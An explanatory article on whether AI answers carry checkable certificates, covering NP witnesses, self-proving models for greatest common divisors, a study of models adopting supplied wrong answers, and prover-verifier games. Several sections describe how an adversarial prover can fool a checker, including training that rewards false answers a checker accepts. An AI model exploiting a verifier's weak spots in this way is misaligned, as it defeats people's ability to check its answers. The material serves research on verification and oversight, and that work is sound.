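# Whether natural-language answers carry checkable certificates

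## What a certificate is and what a prose answer can leave out

In computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, a certificate is extra information that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm it with far less work than finding it took. A completed sudoku is a familiar example. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but checking the rows, columns and boxes takes a minute or two. The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when computer scientists used it to define a class of problems.

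Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, answer in ordinary prose. People increasingly ask them questions they could not answer themselves, or not in the time they have, so they need a way to check an answer without redoing the work. Some answers include one, but others give only a conclusion and a few sentences that sound like support, and then the only real check is to solve the problem again. Researchers have studied this difference in problems ranging from greatest common divisors to research-level proofs, and in factual answers with citations.

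### Witnesses and the class NP

The class in question is NP, and Goldwasser, in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, defines it through its verifier. A set L of true claims belongs to NP if there is a program V and a polynomial p such that

x ∈ L if and only if some w, of length at most p(|x|), makes V(x, w) accept.

V must run in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The string w is called a witness, or certificate. For the claim that some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, the witness is such a setting, and V checks it by substituting the values and evaluating the formula. Finding such a setting can take much longer. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible settings (*Computational Complexity Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so a brute-force search over 50 variables may have to try more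 than a million billion of them.

*A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996) gives a smaller example. At a high-school mathematics contest around 1960, Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. Dividing by every number up to the square root (just under 90) would have worked, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever way was to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

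Suppose the claim is that 8,051 is composite (not prime). Let the witness be a pair of whole numbers, and let V accept when both are greater than 1 and their product is 8,051. The pair (83, 97) passes after one multiplication. A person who receives only the sentence "8,051 is not prime" has to find the factors, and trial division by primes fails 22 times before reaching 83. This difference in work grows much larger with larger numbers. A *Scientific American* column of the 1970s estimated that factoring one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. As Pomerance recounts, the number was factored in 1994 with a method he had devised, and checking the factors still took only one multiplication.

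How much a certificate is worth depends on who has to do the checking. A computer can decide quickly whether a number is composite without being given the factors. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) quotes the complexity theorist Michael Sipser, who had worked hard to show that no fast method existed before other researchers found one. A program that runs such a test can easily check the bare sentence "8,051 is not prime", but a person with a pencil would need to do a lot of work. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors themselves when the number is large.

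### Completeness and soundness

The prover gives an answer and argues for it, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, names two properties that any proof system needs. Completeness means that for every true claim, some prover can get the verifier to accept. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. A verifier needs both to be useful, because it could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

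V is complete if it accepts at least one witness for every true claim, and sound if it rejects every possible string offered for a false one. For example, 8,053 is prime, so V rejects any pair offered as proof that it is composite. If V did not require both numbers to exceed 1, it would accept (1, 8,053), and a similar pair for every other prime. Testing V on honest provers would not reveal this fault, because all their witnesses would still work.

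The theory of proof systems assumes that the prover may try anything to get a false claim accepted. As Goldreich writes, "If the verifier trusts the prover then no proof is needed." The assumption is sensible for a language model even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If training rewards answers that a checker accepts, it also rewards any false answers that the checker accepts, and will tend to produce more of them.

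Soundness can also allow a margin of error. In an interactive proof, the verifier tosses coins and questions the prover, and it must reject a false claim with probability at least one half, whatever strategy the prover follows. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance that it accepts a false claim to less than one in a million. NP is the special case with a single message and no coin tosses. People and models that check prose also make errors, but their error rates have no such bound. An error rate measured on one batch of answers describes that batch, and a prover that looks for the checker's weak spots may fool it much more often.

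### Certifying that nothing exists

"8,051 is composite" is a claim that a factor other than 1 and 8,051 exists, and the prover can certify it by producing one. Claims that nothing of some kind exists are harder to certify. For a formula that no setting of the variables makes true, the obvious proof is what Beame, in *An Introduction to Proof Complexity*, calls a transcript of failed search, which can be exponentially long. Similarly, it is easy to verify that a route through a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) visits every point exactly once, but Wang notes that nobody knows a short certificate for a graph that has no such route.

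Complexity theorists put claims of this sort, whose negations lie in NP, in a class called coNP. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

Some claims that something does not exist can still have short certificates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives factoring as an example. To show that 8,051 has no divisor from 2 to 80, the prover gives the factorisation 83 × 97 and the verifier confirms that both factors are prime. Because a number has only one prime factorisation, no number from 2 to 80 can divide 8,051. Interaction also helps. Goldreich describes interactive proofs that cover all of coNP, if the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier may ask random questions.

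Certifying that a solution exists can take far less data than certifying that none does, as the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows. The problem is whether every whole number from 1 to m can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824 and impossible at 7,825, as *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts. A list of 7,824 colours certifies that it is possible for 7,824. To prove that it is impossible for 7,825, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, ran a solver on 800 processor cores for about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can rebuild the proof.

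Checking that proof was no bargain. For *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), researchers regenerated it in 508 processor-days, spent another 871 converting it to a more detailed format, and then needed 2,608 days to run it through a checker which they had themselves formally verified. That is about five times the cost of generating it. Such a proof gives very strong grounds for belief and saves no labour at all. (A shorter argument may exist. The length of one proof sets no lower limit on the others.)

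Even then, somebody has to translate the conjecture from words into a formula. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists the correctness of that translation first among the things a reader of a computer proof must accept, and says it cannot be formally guaranteed.

### What changes when the answer is prose

Goldreich describes the traditional account of a mathematical proof as a fixed sequence of statements, each either self-evident or derived from earlier ones by self-evident rules. He then replaces "self-evident" with "commonly agreed upon". In formal logic the agreement is a written list of axioms and rules, while in prose it is an understanding between writer and reader. Because readers differ, prose has no verification procedure V fixed in advance.

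Ordinary words are also ambiguous. "8,051 has two factors" is true if "factors" means prime factors, but false if it means divisors, of which there are four. Writers often skip steps, because a proof that included every step would be unreadable. Readers fill in the missing steps, usually without noticing.

Here is a small problem with three grades of answer. Is 8,051 the sum of two perfect squares?

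| The answer | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|
| "No." | Subtract each square from 0² to 63² from 8,051 and see whether a square is left: 64 trials. |
| "No, because 8,051 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4." | Do one division, then work out why two squares can never add up to such a number. |
| "No. An even number 2k has the square 4k², which leaves 0 on division by 4. An odd number 2k + 1 has the square 4k² + 4k + 1, which leaves 1. So two squares add up to a number that leaves 0, 1 or 2. But 8,051 = 4 × 2,012 + 3, which leaves 3." | Expand two squares, add a few remainders and do one division. |

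(The trials can stop at 63 because the smaller of the two squares is at most half of 8,051.) The longest answer takes the least work to check properly. It also certifies that no such squares exist, so "no" has a short certificate here, once somebody has found the argument. The work needed to check the middle answer depends on the reader. A number theorist knows the missing fact and needs a few seconds. Anyone else has to discover and prove that fact, which is nearly the whole problem.

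A missing step makes checking slower, but the more serious problem is that it can lead a reader to accept a false answer. Consider the answer "8,053 is not the sum of two squares, because it leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 8." The remainder is correct, but the conclusion is false, since 22² + 87² = 484 + 7,569 = 8,053. The answer doesn't state which remainders a sum of two squares can leave. Squares leave 0, 1 or 4 on division by 8, so a sum of two squares can leave 1 + 4 = 5. A reader who has just seen the valid argument about 8,051, which has the same form, could easily supply the missing rule out of courtesy and accept the answer. If the writer had been required to list the possible remainders, the list would have included 5.

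According to the PCP theorem, which Goldwasser describes, there is an efficient way to rewrite any NP witness so that a verifier who reads only a constant number of randomly chosen bits has a fair chance of catching any false claim. The rewriting makes a fault detectable almost anywhere the verifier looks. In prose, however, the fault may be a single wrong or missing clause, which a reader who samples a few sentences will probably miss.

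Researchers have tried to give prose a verifier in two main ways. Some train a second model to check it, and others translate the argument into a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every inference.

### Checkability, legibility and faithfulness

People tend to conflate several virtues when they ask a model to "show its work". One is checkability. Answers are checkable by a given verifier if that verifier is approximately complete and sound for them. For example, a program with years of processor time can check the 200-terabyte proof, but no human could read it.

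Legibility is how accurately and quickly a reader, usually a person with limited time, can tell whether a written solution is correct. One measures it by timing people as they judge correct and incorrect solutions. Smooth writing can still be illegible. The sentence about 8,053 and its remainder looks clear and takes five seconds to read, but it is illegible in this sense if most readers wrongly approve it.

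Written steps are faithful if they reflect how the model actually reached its answer. A model might have recalled the factors of 8,051 from its training text and then written out the difference of two squares as though it had worked them out. Those steps would be unfaithful, but 83 × 97 would still be 8,051. Conversely, "I recall that this number is composite" could accurately report where the answer came from and give the reader nothing to check. A faithful trace can also be invalid, because it can accurately record a derivation that contains a mistake.

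A certificate does not need to be faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer. Goldreich remarks that if one cares only about the conclusion, how someone reached it is immaterial. Zero-knowledge proofs are an extreme case, because they convince a verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, every set in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Faithfulness does matter to someone who wants to know how a model reasons, or whether to trust it on the next question, and that person needs evidence other than a certificate.

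### Missing context as a certificate

In the examples so far, which have been mathematical, the problem itself has determined the answer. Much of what people ask models depends on information that the question doesn't contain. The right diagnosis may depend on a test that nobody has run, and the right answer to a factual question may depend on a document the model has not seen. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that the missing information in such tasks plays the role of an NP certificate.

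The proposal rests on a measure from information theory. Let X be the prompt, Y the correct output, and C the context that bears on Y without being in X. The reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. What remains splits in two: 1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ. The term δᵣ covers context that exists and that somebody could supply, such as a codebase or a test result. The term δᵤ covers matters of taste with no settled value. Arithmetic and formal proof have neither gap. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only the resolvable one, and creative writing has the subjective one.

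In an appendix, Majumdar maps these groups to complexity classes. Tasks without a gap correspond to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Tasks with only a resolvable gap correspond to NP, and the missing context cᵣ is the certificate. The verifier accepts y when y = g(x, cᵣ), where g is the rule that gives the right output once the context is complete. Subjective tasks correspond to problems with no efficient verifier. He cautions that this is "not a formal equivalence" and notes that an answer may follow from the prompt and still be intractable to compute.

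Majumdar's scheme puts factoring in the wrong group. The number 8,051 determines its own factors, so no context is missing and the scheme matches the task with P, even though the factors are a textbook NP witness. Majumdar's witness supplies missing information, whereas an NP witness makes up for limited computing time.

The two also differ when the prover is dishonest. An NP verifier must reject a false claim whatever string comes with it. In the appendix, cᵣ is the true context. If the prover supplies it instead, a forged page that gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening will satisfy the formula together with that wrong answer. Context can serve as a certificate only if the verifier can independently establish that it is genuine.

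The framework shows how much a reliable verifier helps when one exists. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or about 92 per cent when p is 5 per cent and k is 50. A verifier can pick out a correct answer from the fifty, whereas choosing the most common answer may well miss it. Majumdar cites measurements by Brown and colleagues on mathematics and programming problems, in which the gap between the two methods grew with the number of attempts. For subjective tasks, he proves that no deterministic verifier that sees only the prompt and the output can always be right, because the set of acceptable outputs depends on the judge.

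He also asks when a checker can catch errors in an unfinished output. In code, a mismatched bracket or a wrong type shows up close to where it occurs, so a checker can work on the part already written. In a poem, almost everything depends on lines still to come. He expects structured formats to make checking along the way more effective, but says his results do not establish the same for splitting a task into subtasks. Prose derivations seem to fall between code and poems. A reader can test the claim that odd squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 as soon as it appears, but can't judge whether the writer has covered every case until the end.

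The forged page, the unstated rule about remainders and the pair (1, 8,053) would each let a false answer through, and in none of these cases would the conclusion alone give the fault away. To find out whether an answer carries a certificate, one therefore has to ask:

- What does the answer hand over besides its conclusion?
- Who checks it, and how much work does the check take compared with solving the problem afresh?
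- What could a false answer get past that checker?

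## Greatest common divisors with a proof that a fixed program checks

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to give this number along with a certificate, which a short hand-written program then checked. They published the paper in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. Because the arithmetic is easy, one can see what the certificate adds and how much training it required.

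### Why 53 passes and no other answer does

For example, given 212 and 159, the model outputs 53 as their greatest common divisor, with the numbers 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier divides 212 and 159 by 53 and finds no remainder, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. Then it computes 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159, gets 53, and accepts.

The divisions show that 53 is a common divisor, and the sum shows that there is no larger one. Suppose some number d divides both, so that 212 = da and 159 = db. Then 53 = 212 − 159 = d(a − b), so d divides 53 and cannot exceed it.

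In general, the prover claims that a positive number y is the greatest common divisor of x₀ and x₁, and sends whole numbers z₀ and z₁. The verifier accepts if y divides both x₀ and x₁ and

y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁.

By Bézout's identity, the greatest common divisor of two integers a and b always equals ax + by for some pair of integers x and y. Checking an answer given with such a pair takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, however long it took to find the pair.

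If the model claims 51, the verifier rejects the claim because dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. If the model claims 1, the divisions succeed, but the model must also supply integers with 212z₀ + 159z₁ = 1. No such integers exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 53. The verifier rejects every false claim, since a wrong answer either does not divide both numbers, as with 51, or is a common divisor that is too small, as with 1.

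A prose answer might say that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is "53, because 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53". This shows only that 53 is a common divisor, and an equally true sentence of the same form would support the answer 1. The reader still has to rule out every larger common divisor. The pair of coefficients can provide a short certificate even for a claim that something doesn't exist. For example, −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1 proves that 46 and 39 have no common divisor above 1.

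The certificate removes the need to trust the model, but it saves little work here, because Euclid's algorithm quickly finds both the divisor and the coefficients.

### An accepted answer compared with a test score

A student who knows that a model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks knows how often it is right on similar questions, but not whether its answer to his own question is right. Amit and colleagues define these two kinds of assurance separately.

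Let μ be the distribution of questions. A model is α-correct if it answers a random question from μ correctly with probability at least α. It is β-self-proving for a verifier V if, with probability at least β, it answers a random question from μ and then gets V to accept the answer. The definition allows V and the model to exchange messages over several rounds, but the divisor proof needs only one message. Both α and β are averages over μ, so both may fall if the questions come from a different distribution.

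Soundness is the property that V rejects false claims. For every question, every wrong answer and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error. This bound applies to each case rather than on average, so it holds for questions unlike any in training and for provers with access to V's code and unlimited computing power. It also implies that a β-self-proving model is at least (β − s)-correct, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

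For the divisor verifier, s is zero, so an accepted answer is certainly right. When s is above zero, acceptance is weaker evidence, because a model that got every question wrong could still have a fraction s of its answers accepted. A user would want to repeat the protocol until s was negligible.

Completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince V of a correct answer. A trained model will sometimes find the right answer but give a faulty proof, so a rejection doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The user can ask again or try a better model.

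### Three ways to train the prover

Transcript Learning trains a model on proofs that the verifier accepts, which for greatest common divisors come from an extended version of Euclid's algorithm. The model sees the two input numbers and learns to reproduce the correct answer and the coefficients one token at a time, much as language models learn ordinary text. Amit and colleagues prove that the method converges if the probability of matching these transcripts is a concave function of the model's parameters and some other conditions hold. Neural networks do not in general satisfy the concavity assumption. The number of samples in their bound grows with the square of the proof's length, which is a reason to prefer short certificates.

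For some problems, no fast program can produce the proofs, but one can sometimes choose a proof first and build the question from it. For example, the factors of p − 1 are hard to find when p is a given large prime. To get both p and the factors, one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. A model trained on such questions may learn patterns specific to the generator and do badly on questions from elsewhere.

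Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no ready-made proofs:

1. Draw a question.
2. Let the model write an answer and a proof.
3. Run the verifier on them.
4. If it accepts, adjust the model to make that output more likely. If it rejects, change nothing.

A model that never produces an acceptable proof would learn nothing this way, so Transcript Learning must first get it to succeed some of the time. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large models, as an implementation of their method. The check in that kind of training may rely on a stored correct answer, which nobody has when a user asks something new. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) singles out self-proving models because their verifier also checks the finished model's answers.

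In the third method, Annotated Transcript Learning, the training text includes intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, up to a fixed number, before the coefficients. For 46 and 39, these steps record the quotients and the remainders 7, 4 and 3. The model also writes such steps when it answers, but a simple program removes them and passes only the final pair to the verifier, so an error in the steps does no harm if the pair is correct.

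### What the experiment found

The model was a GPT-style network with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Amit and colleagues trained it from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, written in base 210, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with accepted proof | Right answer without one |
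|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The model trained only on answers is the most accurate, but it makes about two mistakes in a thousand answers, and nothing identifies them. The annotated model makes about 14. The verifier rejects all of these, along with about 26 correct answers, and the remaining 960 are certain to be correct. For most purposes, that certainty seems worth losing one percentage point of accuracy.

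With plain Transcript Learning, rejections are much less informative. The verifier rejected almost 40 per cent of the answers, and about 97 per cent of the rejected answers were correct. The model often gave the correct divisor but failed to prove it. The annotations helped with the proof. In the training text, the answer comes right after the two input numbers, before any of the working, so the extra steps could help the model find the coefficients but not the divisor.

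At every cutoff that Amit and colleagues tried, the annotated models proved more answers than they could have by running Euclid's algorithm only for the number of steps shown in training. The models therefore learned more than how to run a few steps of the algorithm.

Reinforcement learning worked but was slow, taking four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. The runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each. The size of the gain from reinforcement learning is uncertain because the paper gives three different starting points: 60.3, 48 and 40 per cent. It gives the final figure as 78.3 per cent in the results table and 79.3 per cent in the text.

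### The verifier has to exist beforehand

Amit and colleagues could write their verifier because "greatest common divisor" has an exact definition and Bézout's identity provides a way to test it. To do the same for another task, someone must first define what counts as a correct answer, then design a protocol and prove it sound. These requirements are a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the task, because in theory interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including problems far harder than factoring. Each task in this work also needed its own trained model, although Amit and colleagues suggest that one model could learn to satisfy many verifiers.

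Most questions in prose lack such a definition. Even for a word problem, the program may be able to check only part of the answer. Suppose a florist has 212 roses and 159 tulips, and wants to make as many identical bouquets as possible with no flowers left over. The answer is 53 bouquets, each with four roses and three tulips. The program can certify that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, but it cannot check that the question calls for a greatest common divisor. If the florist had asked for the fewest bouquets, 53 would be the wrong answer, but the same certificate would still pass.

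*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that learn their task and notes that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers. An even simpler substitute than a learned verifier is to ask an existing language model to check the answer, without a guarantee that it will.

### When a language model receives the candidate

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models treat an answer that someone else supplies. They tested twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters, but not the largest commercial systems. In one task, the model had to find values for the variables that make a random logical formula true, which is far harder than checking proposed values. Each formula was a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", all of which had to be true.

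Kawada and Kellis ran three kinds of trial on the same formulas, each with its own prompt. In generation trials, the model tried to solve a formula. In checking trials, it judged whether a proposed setting for a formula was valid. In use trials, it tried to solve a formula after being given a proposed setting in a user's sentence or a tool's output.

The adoption figures of 0.93 to 1.00 are the share of use trials in which the supplied setting broke at least one clause and the model returned that same setting as its final answer. Each model went through 236,820 such trials. The use trials asked for a solution, not a verdict, so adoption does not measure how often models judge bad settings to be valid.

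In the abstract, Kawada and Kellis describe models integrating candidates "even after internally verifying their invalidity". The verdicts come from separate checking trials, so this doesn't mean that a model writes "invalid" and then gives the setting anyway. Kawada and Kellis also computed each model's adoption rate on only the settings it had rejected in the checking trials. When the checking prompt allowed written working, this rate also ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 bad settings in the checking trials and adopted every one of them in the use trials.

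When the models could write out their working as they checked, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90 per cent of the bad settings, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73 per cent. That test contained only bad settings, so it measures something like soundness, not completeness. When the prompt demanded a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance across valid and bad settings together. The models did better on individual clauses, where eleven had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on valid and invalid cases) between 67 and 100 per cent.

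The models may have adopted the supplied answers so often because they had no better answers of their own. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6 per cent of the formulas unaided, so repeating the supplied answer rarely replaced a correct one. This probably explains part of the result, but supplied errors also displaced answers that models could find themselves. On one group of arithmetic problems, supplying a wrong candidate close to the true value cut the success rate from 76 to 22 per cent.

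Arithmetic also allows quick partial checks. The value of 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so checking the last digit rules out 138 but not 137, which is also wrong. Kawada and Kellis found that they could read from Llama-3.1-8B's activations whether a candidate had the right last digit. Pushing the activations in that direction barely changed Llama's answers, but the same intervention did change Gemma-4-E4B's. Apparently, a model's activations can encode that a candidate fails a test without this affecting the model's answer.

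The pattern has exceptions. In physics and biology tasks, models adopted 42 to 99 per cent of the candidates they had rejected elsewhere. Correctly rejecting a candidate measurably lowered adoption when the task was to write the complementary strand of a DNA sequence in reverse, which a model can check letter by letter. Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer wrong candidates as it wrote more before answering, with the rate falling from 45 to 21 per cent. Ten of the twelve models typically wrote almost nothing, although the prompt allowed thousands of tokens.

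Anyone who uses a language model as a verifier should therefore ask for its verdict in a separate step, give it room to write out its working, and let ordinary code act on the verdict. This still doesn't provide the kind of guarantee available for divisors, because the rejection rates here are averages. Llama-3.1-8B approved about a fifth of the bad settings even when allowed to write out its working, and a prover could search for bad settings that it approves.

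## Small games in which the checker learns what counts as proof

Amit and colleagues could write a check by hand using Bézout's identity, but for most questions nobody knows how to write one. Anil, Zhang and colleagues tried to get a check by training two neural networks together in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). The verifier, which is small or sees only part of the problem, has to answer a yes-or-no question. The prover is stronger and always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". If the training works, the verifier learns what evidence to require and the prover learns to supply it.

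### The two objectives

For a question x with the correct answer y, the prover sends a message z and the verifier gives a probability p to each answer. Training tries to lower two losses, each averaged over the questions:

verifier's loss = −log p(y | x, z)

prover's loss = −log p(yes | x, z)

The verifier's loss is zero when it is certain of the correct answer, and the prover's loss is zero when the verifier is certain of "yes". When "yes" is correct, good evidence lowers both losses. Otherwise, the prover can lower its loss only by misleading the verifier. The same prover therefore produces both the honest proofs and the forgeries that the verifier needs for training.

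Anil and colleagues want the verifier to be complete and sound, which they express as perfect recall and perfect precision (the share of accepted claims that are true). As in NP, the prover sends a single message, and only "yes" answers need a proof.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

A network's weights fix its strategy, which is what it will do on every question. The outcome depends on the order in which the two networks choose their strategies. If they choose simultaneously, the natural outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can lower its own loss by changing alone. In Stackelberg play, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other will pick its best reply.

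A game with two messages, simplified from an example by Anil and colleagues, shows the difference. A doorman who can't see the accounts has to decide whether a guest has paid. Half of the guests have. An agent who can see the accounts always wants the guest let in, and sends the doorman either a receipt or a blank card. The agent can always send a blank card, but can send a receipt only if the guest has paid.

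Suppose the agent (the prover) either shows every receipt there is or sends only blanks. The doorman (the verifier) either checks, giving "paid" a probability of 99 per cent on a receipt and 1 per cent on a blank, or ignores the message and always says 50 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, the average losses are:

| | Verifier checks | Verifier ignores the message |
|---|---|---|
| Prover shows receipts | verifier 0.01, prover 3.33 | verifier 1, prover 1 |
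| Prover sends only blanks | verifier 3.33, prover 6.64 | verifier 1, prover 1 |

If the verifier commits first, it compares the prover's best reply to each strategy it could choose. Against a verifier that checks, the prover does better by showing receipts (a loss of 3.33 rather than 6.64), which leaves the verifier with a loss of 0.01. Ignoring the message would give the verifier a loss of 1, so it commits to checking, and the receipt works as a certificate.

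If the prover commits first, the result is reversed. If it showed receipts, the verifier would check them, and the prover would lose 3.33, nearly all of it on guests who hadn't paid. If it sends only blanks, the verifier can do no better than guess, and the prover loses only 1, so it sends blanks. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of drowning out information. The failure depends on the logarithm in the prover's loss, which makes the loss from each confident rejection large. If the prover cared only about its average chance of a "yes", both strategies would give it 50 per cent.

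When the prover and verifier move simultaneously, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In one, the prover shows receipts and the verifier checks them. In the other, the prover sends only blanks and the verifier ignores them. To get from the second outcome to the first, both would have to switch together, because a verifier who started checking would find only blanks, and a prover who started showing receipts would be ignored.

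The players must also choose their strategies before they know which question they will face. If the verifier chooses after learning that this particular guest has paid, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" and make no mistakes without learning anything about receipts. Anil and colleagues list eight orders of play, based on when the question and its answer could be revealed, and four of them fail in this way.

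They prove that in the two orders where the verifier commits before anyone knows the question, every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol, and every such protocol is an equilibrium. A verifier that sometimes misses a true claim, or that some prover can fool, has a loss above zero. Switching to a perfect verifier would lead the prover to respond with correct proofs and bring that loss down to zero, so an imperfect verifier is never at equilibrium.

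### What two pairs of networks learned

Anil and colleagues' first experiment used a game similar to the doorman's. The prover receives one random bit and is trained to make the verifier answer that the bit is 1. It sends one of 16 tokens, but it can't send "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1. It can send the other 14 tokens with either bit. The verifier receives only the token. The prover and verifier were small fully connected networks, with two hidden layers for the prover and one for the verifier. The verifier soon learned to answer 0 when it received "0", and after about 400 iterations it answered 1 only when it received "1".

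The second task was a visual search. Each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one plus sign, three pixels wide, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. The prover, a convolutional network (a standard design for images), received the whole image and sent a message of 32 numbers. The verifier converted those numbers into positions for four magnified windows on the image and classified what they showed. It could ignore the message when placing the windows.

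The two networks learned a protocol based on coordinates. The prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier looked there, accepting if it found a blue plus and rejecting if it didn't.

High accuracy during training would not have shown that such a protocol was sound. The verifier might have learned to spot a quirk in the messages this particular prover sent with false claims, which a different prover might not share. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they used a powerful optimiser to adjust the messages for individual questions directly to make the verifier accept. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer.

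| Frozen verifier | True claims accepted | False claims rejected, prover trained further | False claims rejected, messages optimised directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit task, game | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bit task, helpful prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus task, game | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Plus task, helpful prover | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper labels the rejection figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The captions call the same quantity specificity, which is the share of false claims rejected, and that fits.)

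The verifiers that had trained with a helpful prover failed completely, accepting everything once the prover became adversarial. A helpful prover can use any signal to mean "yes", and a verifier that never sees false claims in training doesn't learn to require a signal that is hard to fake.

On the bit task, Anil and colleagues kept training until the frozen verifier's scores reached 100 per cent. On the plus task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. Because the results were selected in these ways, they show that training can find a robust verifier but give little evidence of how often it does. Anil and colleagues also note that the verifier might accept false proofs that neither attack found.

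### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about committing first assumes that a perfect verifier is among the available choices, that the prover can produce the proofs this verifier needs, and that the prover always finds its best reply. Under these assumptions, the game selects the perfect protocol, but it cannot create one if none exists. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that in many classification problems, no strategy is perfectly sound and complete if the certificate has to be short. They instead measure soundness and completeness on test data.

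*Neural Interactive Proofs* explains that a proof system whose verifier never accepts a false claim can only handle problems in NP, so the extra power of interactive proofs depends on tolerating some error. But the theorem fails when a small error is allowed. The paper gives a problem with four possible inputs that has a valid but imperfect proof system, and shows that the verifier-first equilibrium is not a valid proof system. One of the true claims is so common and so hard to recognise that the verifier lowers its average loss by accepting nearly everything.

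In that setup, the players' losses are averaged over questions, while soundness concerns the worst case. *Neural Interactive Proofs* restores the match between equilibria and valid proof systems by scoring both players on their worst question and allowing several rounds of messages. But learning from a finite sample to do well on the worst question is harder, and requires either a sufficiently regular problem or an adversary that searches for bad questions.

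Some protocols also need the verifier to speak. In one experiment in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from the labelling. A verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. With several rounds of messages, the verifier learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. The one-message game brought no improvement. Nor did two versions with a second prover, in which the researchers think this method was harder to learn. (A complete list of matching points would also be a certificate, and would need only one message, if the message had room for it.)

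### What gradient training does not guarantee

The theorem describes equilibria, and training has to reach one. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Finding a verifier-first equilibrium this way would require each update to the verifier to account for how the prover will respond. Anil and colleagues thought this would take too much computation, so they instead sought a Nash equilibrium by updating the two networks in turn. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which the prover sends blanks and the verifier ignores them.

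To avoid that outcome, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update on the bit task, and on the plus task they first trained the prover briefly to solve the problem itself, so that its early messages would contain useful information. Training it this way for too long made the results worse.

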